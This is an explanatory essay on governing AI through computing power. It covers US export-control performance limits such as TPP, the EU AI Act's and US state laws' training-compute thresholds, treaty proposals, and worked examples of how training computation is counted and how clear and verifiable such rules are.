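# What makes rules on AI computing power enforceable: clarity, detectable violations and independent verification

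## Rules on AI chips, and what enforcing them requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors, and since 2022 governments have increasingly tried to govern AI by regulating those processors. The United States restricts which countries and companies may buy the most powerful chips. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Treaty drafters have proposed international caps on training, and engineers have sketched designs for chips that would report on their own use. This approach is called compute governance, where "compute" is short for computing power. A compute rule is any rule that restricts access to AI chips or puts conditions on their use.

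Such a rule does little unless someone can enforce it. Enforcement requires at least that the company and the government can both tell what the rule forbids, that someone notices when the company breaks it, and that the evidence comes from a source other than the company.

### Chips and the units that measure them

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of a neural network's computation. It is also called an accelerator or a GPU (graphics processing unit). The second name comes from the chips' original use, drawing computer graphics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "AI chip" for high-end products meant for data centres, and most compute rules target those products too. The usual reference point is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia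 that draws up to 700 watts.

Training a model means passing large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the model, or inference, means using those numbers to respond to users' requests. Training takes more computation than any other step in building a model, but a company can then run many copies of the model for as long as customers want them. Developers also use chips for research, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts separately from training and inference. A limit on training therefore leaves much chip use unrestricted.

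The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need about 320 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need just under twelve days at peak speed, but real training runs would take longer because they do not keep every chip at its peak.

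Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its capacity. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total AI computing capacity sold by then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the group's estimate that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice New York City's consumption. The unit is rough because arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, so in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that also takes in memory and communication between chips.

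US export law has a measure of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can, at most, in theory, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several sizes, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

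NVIDIA lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for data with many zeros, and the speed is half that without it, according to a footnote in the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024). BIS counts only performance without the shortcut, so the TPP is about 989 times 16, or roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

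Anyone with the sales brochure can repeat that calculation, which is much of TPP's appeal. BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so nobody has to test a chip to classify it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the measure after exporters complained that they could not tell how to calculate the previous one.

### Why regulate chips rather than data or algorithms

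The standard argument dates from February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues named four properties of computing power that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. It is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas people can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm. It is also quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. Very few firms make the chips or the lithography machines that print their circuits, so a government can regulate most of the supply through those firms.

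In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the computation needed for any given ability, so a model that once required a conspicuous cluster will later need one too small to attract notice. They argue that the most capable models will still come from whoever has the most chips, as long as extra computation keeps improving performance. That works for a rule aimed at the most capable models, but much less well for one meant to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading. Some specialised models never needed much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues also warn that close monitoring of computing could expose private data and strengthen authoritarian governments, and they would exempt small-scale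 users altogether.

Two of the four properties look too weak in 2026 to support the argument. When the argument was new, a purchase of 10,000 H100s was conspicuous. That many chips is now less than a thousandth of the world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, and the chips themselves would draw about 7 megawatts. A cluster of that size is still a large industrial installation, but there are now many more places to hide one.

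The other weak point is quantifiability. A chip's speed is on its datasheet, but usually only its owner knows how many operations it performed last month and for whom. Sastry and colleagues treated three different things as one when they wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Ansari (2026) makes a similar criticism of export controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that they depend on checking who uses a chip after the sale but provide no way to do so.

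### Four families of rule

Export controls govern where chips may go and who may have them. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and an exporter needs the agency's permission, called a licence, to send a listed chip to a restricted destination. The list includes data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that have high performance for their area. China has long been the main target. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user the rules forbid. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sales. A licence can also carry conditions.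 A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

Cloud customer checks address a gap in export controls. A company can rent chips in another country and use them over a network without possessing them, which is known as remote access. BIS (2026) justified the November rule on the grounds that customers could get around limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. The usual remedy is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, borrowed from banking, in which the provider has to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The January rule already required Chinese buyers to screen their own users in this way. Ansari points out that a single provider's check is limited because a customer it turns away can split the work among several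 others.

Limits on training computation apply to what developers do with chips, whoever owns them. So far, exceeding these limits has triggered legal duties rather than being banned. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reporting above 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Several treaty proposals would ban anyone from exceeding a threshold.

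Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or restrict its use. One design counts operations against a prepaid allowance and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. These mechanisms are partly rules themselves and partly tools for enforcing the other three kinds of rule. Ansari lists twenty and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take eighteen months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

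### The parts of a rule

A compute rule is easier to assess part by part, because one weak part can undermine the others. BIS's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, has all the usual parts. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "AI", following an executive order on terminology. The table draws on the rule and on the interpretation in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

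| Part | In the remote-access rule |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Exporters, re-exporters and anyone transferring chips within a country, including owners and operators of foreign data centres |
| Object | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them, with related software and technology |
| Act | Supplying these to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
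| Threshold | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones |
| State of mind | "Knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will serve this use |
| Exceptions | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| Response | A licence requirement, with case-by-case review; data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" |

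At 15,800 TPP each, the threshold comes to about 760 H100s. It limits computing capacity but not how long a customer can use it. Running at full speed, 760 H100s would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in about five months. At realistic speeds they would take longer but still reach it. The provision on linked data centres blocks one simple way around the threshold, which is to spread a large customer over several buildings.

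The rule covers more than sales. Suppose a data centre in a third country bought its chips lawfully, for local customers, and a year later begins renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese firm. It now needs a licence, even though no chips have moved and customs officers have had nothing to inspect. The word "knowledge" also makes the rule harder to enforce, because an enforcer has to show something about what the exporter knew, as well as where the computing power went. BIS tries to make ignorance harder to claim by requiring exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

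### Three criteria

A rule is clear if the regulated party and the enforcer can both tell, before anyone acts, whether it forbids an act. Detectability is the chance that someone able to respond will notice a violation in time for the response to matter. Independent verification means checking compliance using evidence that the regulated party does not control. A rule can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third.

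The rule "do not train dangerous models" is too unclear to enforce. Even if a government inspector in every data centre watched every training run on her own instruments, without relying on the company's word, she could not tell which runs broke the rule. The developer could not tell before starting a run either.

A rule could instead prohibit owners from running more than 10^25 operations on their chips, but require no reports. The limit would be clear to both sides. If each chip also carried a sealed counter that only the inspectorate could open, an inspection would show whether the owner had complied, using evidence the owner could not alter. But nothing would prompt an inspection. The owner could exceed the cap, finish the model and release it before anyone had a reason to check.

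If the cap stays the same but the owner installs a meter that sends the running total to the regulator every hour, the regulator learns of an accidental overrun almost immediately. But the owner chose the meter, maintains it and can adjust it, and the regulator has no second source to compare it with.

Without independent verification, violations also tend to be harder to detect. The meter works well when its owner is merely careless, but an owner who means to cheat can send a false total and hide the overrun. Real thresholds on training computation are close to this case. Ansari found that both the EU's threshold and the revoked American one relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

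## When a rule is clear: the case of limits on training computation

Legal limits on training computation depend on figures that developers report about themselves. Developers need to know what to count before anyone can check whether their figures are true. A rough count is enough for most models, since a company at a thousandth of the limit doesn't need a precise total. Close to the limit, two honest companies with identical records could get totals on opposite sides of it if they include different things.

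### What legal theorists mean by a clear rule

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver divided the precision of a rule into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the rulemaker wanted.

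Diver used the retirement of airline pilots as an example. A ban on flying after age 60 is perfectly clear, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident seems closer to the purpose, but people will interpret it differently. A set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements could be both objective and accurate, but applying it would take a lot of work. Diver doubted that any wording could avoid these trade-offs.

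For enforcement, clarity combines transparency and accessibility. Congruence is separate, since a clear rule can still be a bad one. Diver suggested an experiment that would measure all three qualities. For a training limit, twenty compliance lawyers would get the same training records, and each would say whether the model is over the limit. The share who agree with one another measures transparency, the time they take measures accessibility, and the share of answers that match what the rulemaker wanted measures congruence. Diver thought such measures expensive and imperfect, but imagining the experiment is useful when a rule looks clear on paper.

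According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wanted enacted rules to be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and he wanted officials to act in line with the rules as declared. (Fuller called this last demand congruence, a term Diver used for the fit between a rule and its purpose rather than its application.) Much modern law is technical, and on one common view it is clear enough if competent professionals can get a reliable picture of what it requires. A limit in FLOP meets that standard if engineers can work it out, even though most citizens could not. Stability also matters here, because a developer plans a large training run well before it starts and needs to know which limit will apply when it ends.

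Precision also costs money. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, which get their content afterwards when a court or agency applies them. "Do not exceed 10^25 FLOP" is a rule, and "do not train a dangerous model" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret each time. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S and s. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds

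(R − S) / (s − r)

Rules suit questions that many people face often. Few companies train models near 10^25 FLOP, which weakens the case for a rule there. But Kaplow pointed out that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, and a developer needs to know that before deciding whether to start a months-long training run. He also treated complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards. Diver's medical tables, for example, are complex but still a rule.

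The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same reasoning. The Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on these models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It concluded that it could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and it wanted a test that many different companies could check easily. It chose training computation, which developers can estimate from the size of the model and the amount of data. As a first indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The better-known threshold of 10^25 FLOP comes from the Act itself and defines a smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

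### Unclear rules and misdirected ones

The legal theorist Lawrence Solum distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have more than one sense, from vague terms, which have borderline cases, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A definition can remove an ambiguity by picking one sense, but it can only narrow vagueness, because the words of the definition usually have borderline cases of their own. A third defect is instability, which occurs when a rule changes from one year to the next, even if its wording is clear at any given time.

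The EU's rules for counting training compute contain both ambiguity and vagueness. "Training compute" has two meanings in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For a model that has systemic risk, or might turn out to have it, the term covers the cumulative total, including work such as generating training data. The Commission defines both meanings, so a careful reader can usually tell which one applies. The limits of the cumulative total are vague, because the Act's preamble extends it to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The Commission did not think a complete list of those activities was feasible, so it gave a general principle that developers should count everything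 that contributed, or will contribute, to what the model can do.

The threshold changed before the guidelines were final. *EU Commission* (2025), a client note from the law firm Orrick, reports that the consultation draft set the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 FLOP and that the final text, published less than three months after the consultation opened, raised it to 10^23. The Commission explained that the models below 10^23 in its original sample came from academics and non-profit groups doing research, and that it did not consider these models typical of what the law should cover. The correction was sensible, but a company that planned around the draft would have used a threshold ten times too low.

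A rule can avoid all three defects and still be misspecified, meaning that it is clear about a proxy but the proxy doesn't match what the rulemaker cares about. Diver's extreme example was a rule that nobody with a surname ending in a vowel may be a pilot. Training computation is a much better proxy than that, but the European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One of its examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. The model meets the numerical test for a general-purpose model although it can do only one thing, so the Commission allows an exception for models that turn out to be narrow. The exception brings the rule closer to its purpose but makes it less transparent, because someone now has to judge whether a model is narrow enough. Diver had described the same problem with letting robust sixty-year-old pilots keep flying,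 which would require the regulator to define "robust".

Unclear rules and misspecified rules need different fixes. More detailed definitions help with an unclear rule, but they only make a misspecified one describe the wrong thing more exactly.

### Rules about what someone knows

US export controls often depend on what the exporter knows. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts, so an exporter gains little by staying deliberately ignorant.

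Suppose two American suppliers sell identical servers to the same data centre in Malaysia, which then rents them to a Chinese company in quantities that require a licence. One supplier's sales team had seen a slide naming the Chinese customer, while the other's had made the usual enquiries and seen nothing of the kind. The first supplier probably needed a licence and the second probably did not, but an inspector could not tell the two sales apart by examining the servers.

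A rule about a state of mind is less clear than a rule about an object. Anyone can calculate a chip's speed from its datasheet before the sale and get the same answer as BIS. Whether an exporter had knowledge depends on what was in its files, who had read them, and how probable something must be to count as "high" probability. The regulations give no number for this. The exporter also has to guess how its evidence will look later to an official who already knows where the computing power went.

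Lawmakers accept some loss of transparency in the definition to avoid two problems. If liability depended only on where the chips ended up, honest sellers could be punished for frauds they could not have discovered. If it required certainty on the seller's part, sellers would learn not to ask questions. A regulator can recover some of the lost transparency by listing the checks an exporter must make, because records can show whether the exporter made them.

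Training limits are mostly about quantities, but they also depend on what the developer knows. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of the point when "it becomes known that it will be met". Because it can be unclear when a developer knows this, the Commission asks developers to record an estimate of the computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start then. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking its total during training.

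### The limits in law and in treaty proposals

The EU sets its threshold in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training, added up over every stage, has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed several other parts, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

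The American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is similar, but also requires outside audits. Because California's text mentions integers, a developer can't argue that training arithmetic done on whole numbers doesn't count, an argument the EU's wording leaves open.

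Some treaty drafters would go further than these laws and ban training above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI through its hardware and finds that four specify numerical limits. Two, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP. The proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10^24.

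| Text | Main threshold (FLOP) | Effect of passing it | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties | 10^23 as a first test of whether a model is general-purpose |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and reporting duties | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Also a revenue test of $500 million |
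| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | Ban above 10^23 after pretraining; monitoring from 10^22, and of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban | Licence from 10^25; cluster speed capped at 10^19 FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | Licence from 10^25; cluster speed capped at 10^20 FLOP a second |

The limits set by the bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about three days to reach the lowest limit and eight years to reach the highest. Some of the gap reflects disagreement about how much computation it takes to build something dangerous, and a clear limit can still be set at the wrong level.

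The speed caps are easier to apply than the limits on total computation because they depend only on the hardware. A cap of 10^19 operations a second is about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, so an owner can work out from the datasheet whether a cluster exceeds it before switching anything on. A total also depends on how long the chips ran and what they were doing. The speed caps also make the totals harder to exceed. Under Miotti and colleagues' limits, the largest lawful cluster would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 operations.

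### Counting one model, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 125 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers divide text. This first and usually largest stage is pretraining. The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating the computation. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training, in which each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the parameters should change. The result is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The other method starts from the chips:

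C = N × L × H × U

This multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed in use. Ten thousand H100s running for 22 days at 40% also give about 7.5 × 10^24. The two methods can disagree. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission lets developers exclude this repeated work, but a count based on chip use will include it unless someone subtracts it.

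At this point the model is a quarter below the EU limit. The developer then uses an earlier model to write private training data and keeps only the best tenth of it. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a second model, called a reward model, scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the first model towards the high-scoring ones. The table gives invented but plausible amounts for each step. For California, it follows the statute's wording, which counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

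| Step | 10^24 FLOP | EU guidance | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.5 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data, most of it discarded | 1.2 | Counts in full | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning: producing attempts | 1.0 | Counts under the general principle | Probably counts |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the model | 0.4 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: scoring the attempts | 0.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
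| Training the reward model | 0.2 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | 0.6 | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The EU total is 10.1 × 10^24, just over the limit. Scoring would add another 0.1 × 10^24. The guidelines exempt the computation used to train a reward model but don't mention the computation used to run one. Under the general principle, running it probably counts, because the scores contribute to what the model learns.

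The presumption applies here only because the discarded data counts. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them all to find the 10. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that nobody may be able to tell it from other public data. If our developer had published its synthetic data, its total would be 8.9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, even though the model would be the same. The exemption rewards openness, which may be a good thing but is unrelated to how capable the model is.

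California's limit of 10^26 is ten times higher, so this model falls well short of it however its computation is counted. If every amount were ten times larger, the developer would exceed California's limit only if the synthetic data counted. The statute does not mention synthetic data, and a lawyer could argue that generating the data is either part of the training run or preparation for the run.

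The EU also allows for error. An estimate is acceptable if, in the developer's best judgement, the true total is within 30% of it. A report of 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true total just over the limit, and a report of 14 × 10^24 could mean one just under it. Reports between those figures are borderline, and our model falls in that range whether or not the developer publishes its data. The Commission still asks for the figure to two significant digits. The tolerance is reasonable because developers must often estimate before training is complete, and they have to document their assumptions.

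Developers can also choose how precise their numbers are. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. A developer that switches its H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do the same training in about half the time, with no change to its total number of operations. TPP depends on the length of the numbers, so a company cannot convert one measure to the other without knowing how it ran its chips.

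**Distillation.** The developer now wants a cheaper model, so it trains one with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them generated by the large model. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the tokens adds about 0.25 × 10^24. Under the EU guidance, the developer does not have to count the computation that trained the large model, so the small model's total is about a seventh of the limit, however much of the large model's ability it has gained.

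If the developer instead makes the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what remains, the small model is over the limit, because the computation that produced its starting parameters counts toward its total. Two small models of similar ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit because their training began differently. It is also unclear whether the distilled model is a new model at all. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another starts.

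By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost was more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

**Modification by another firm.** Suppose a second company trains the large model further on legal documents. If this takes more than a third of the original model's computation, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties. For an original trained with 10.1 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is about 3.4 × 10^24. A company that exceeds it has modified a model with systemic risk, so the presumption applies to the new model and the company must notify the Commission.

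The rule is harder to apply when the original model is just below the limit. Say the first developer did publish its synthetic data, so that its model's total is 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second company adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is then 10.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the limit. But the second company has added less than a third of the original model's computation, so under the Commission's test it is not the provider, and the first developer is not responsible for someone else's changes. It appears that neither has to notify anyone. The test is only "indicative", so the Commission could decide otherwise, but neither company could be sure of that beforehand.

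If the second company does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, a substitute test applies. Because the original is not classed as having systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP. The second company has used sixty times that amount, so it becomes the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP. Whether the same training on the same model creates a duty therefore depends on what the company knows, which is the difficulty that export lawyers have with diverted chips.

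California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A firm that makes modest changes to someone else's very large model therefore seems to fall outside the law, even though the resulting model is over the threshold.

### How thresholds age

A fixed limit goes out of date and can end up too low or too high. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a limit equal to the largest training run would be a quarter of the largest run after one year and a sixteenth after two. The EU's limit has had this problem since enforcement began. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected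 to exceed it within months. The Act is aimed at models that match the most advanced, so a threshold that also catches dozens of others is too low. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty limit has to fall over time to keep preventing dangerous capabilities. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 10^25 would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over three years.

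Whether the 10^25 threshold is becoming too low or too high depends on the rule's purpose. A regulator should raise it as the leading developers scale up if the aim is to supervise them, but lower it if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold, but it defines systemic risk partly by effects on public health and security, which do not become less serious as the best models improve.

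Computation after pretraining further complicates limits on training. In the example above it made up about a quarter of the EU total, and for a developer starting from an existing model it can make up the whole total. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for training as a whole. The EU has no separate limit and adds the stages together, but its texts differ on when to stop counting. The preamble to the Act refers to work done "prior to deployment", whereas the European Commission expects developers to keep tracking the total throughout a model's life, including after release. A developer that improves its model every month would be wise to follow the Commission. A limit on training also doesn't cover the longer reasoning that lets a finished model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

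Defenders of thresholds reply that the number was meant as a first filter, not as a final judgment of which models are dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using it this way, to pick out models for closer examination. On this view, a threshold needs to be easy to apply and available early, and it can sometimes be wrong as long as a better test follows.

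In outline, the EU lets a developer over the limit argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results and design details. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot use the safeguards it has added as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months.

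This largely answers the complaint that the limit catches too many models, though each developer has to produce its own rebuttal. It works less well for models that the limit misses. A developer over the threshold has to come forward, but the Commission has to find models below it on its own, and it may not notice a distilled model released with little publicity. The second test is also much less clear than the first. The Commission has said that the level of "high-impact capabilities" will change as models improve, so a developer can no longer tell whether its model qualifies just by adding up its training computation.

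Updating the threshold would help, but it would make the rule less stable. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk has dropped down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and member governments had asked for one. California's law has a state department recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting in 2027. The legislature still has to act on the recommendations, which gives developers some warning.

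The filter argument does not help the treaty proposals much, because under a ban the number alone decides whether a developer has broken the rule. A developer just over the EU's limit has to send a notice and may then argue about it, whereas one just over Scher and colleagues' limit has broken an international agreement. An error margin of 30% is tolerable under the EU's rule, but under the treaty it would leave inspectors and developers arguing over any run between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty would need a much stricter counting rule than any now in force, or a second, lower limit at which developers have to stop and ask whether they may continue.

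## Chip performance limits in US export rules

Two honest developers can calculate different amounts of compute for the same training run. Exporters of AI chips can more easily tell whether a rule applies, because BIS sets its performance limits on properties of the chip itself, which manufacturers publish to attract customers. These limits are the most precise compute rules in force, so they are a good test of how far clarity can make a rule enforceable.

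The table lists the main versions of the limits since 2022 and the chips that fell on either side of them. "Links" are the connections between chips, "memory" is how fast a chip reads from its memory, and "density" is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Limit | Chip | TPP and other figures | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A100 | 4,992; links 600 GB/s | Licence needed |
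| | A800 | 4,992; links 400 GB/s | No licence needed |
| | H800 | about 15,800; links 400 GB/s | No licence needed |
| October 2023: TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | A800 and H800 | As above | Licence needed |
| | H20 | 2,368; density 2.9 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| January 2026: TPP below 21,000 and memory below 6,500 GB/s | H200 | 15,832; memory 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
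| | MI325X | 20,918; memory 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| | MI350X | about 36,900; memory 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

### Speed and links, 2022

The first limits took effect in October 2022 and applied to sales to China. BIS required a licence only if a chip's speed multiplied by bit length, an early version of TPP, was at least 4,800 and the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Data transfer speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials start from the position that they will refuse.

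The A100, then Nvidia's main data-centre chip, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had probably set the limits with that chip in mind, and Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two numbers to fall outside the rule. Within weeks it was offering the A800, which matched the A100 at arithmetic but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. In a statement to Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The second assurance was necessary because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" faster links.

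Nvidia then did the same with its next generation of chips. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* described the H800 as an H100 with similar cuts. The H800 had more than three times the threshold speed and still needed no licence.

Nvidia could easily apply the 2022 test, but it was harder to apply to less conventional chips. For some kinds of circuit, BIS told exporters to count 2N − 1 operations for every N inputs. A unit that multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running total has two inputs, or three if the running total counts as an input. The formula therefore gives three or five operations, while the industry counts two. BIS replaced the measure a year later because exporters complained about the calculation.

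### Density and the H20, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on link speed and adopted total processing performance (TPP) as its main measure, because it had learned that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more then needed a licence regardless of link speed, which ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800.

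BIS added performance density because buyers could have got round a limit on TPP alone by buying more, smaller chips. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. A second tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could send second-tier chips to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days.

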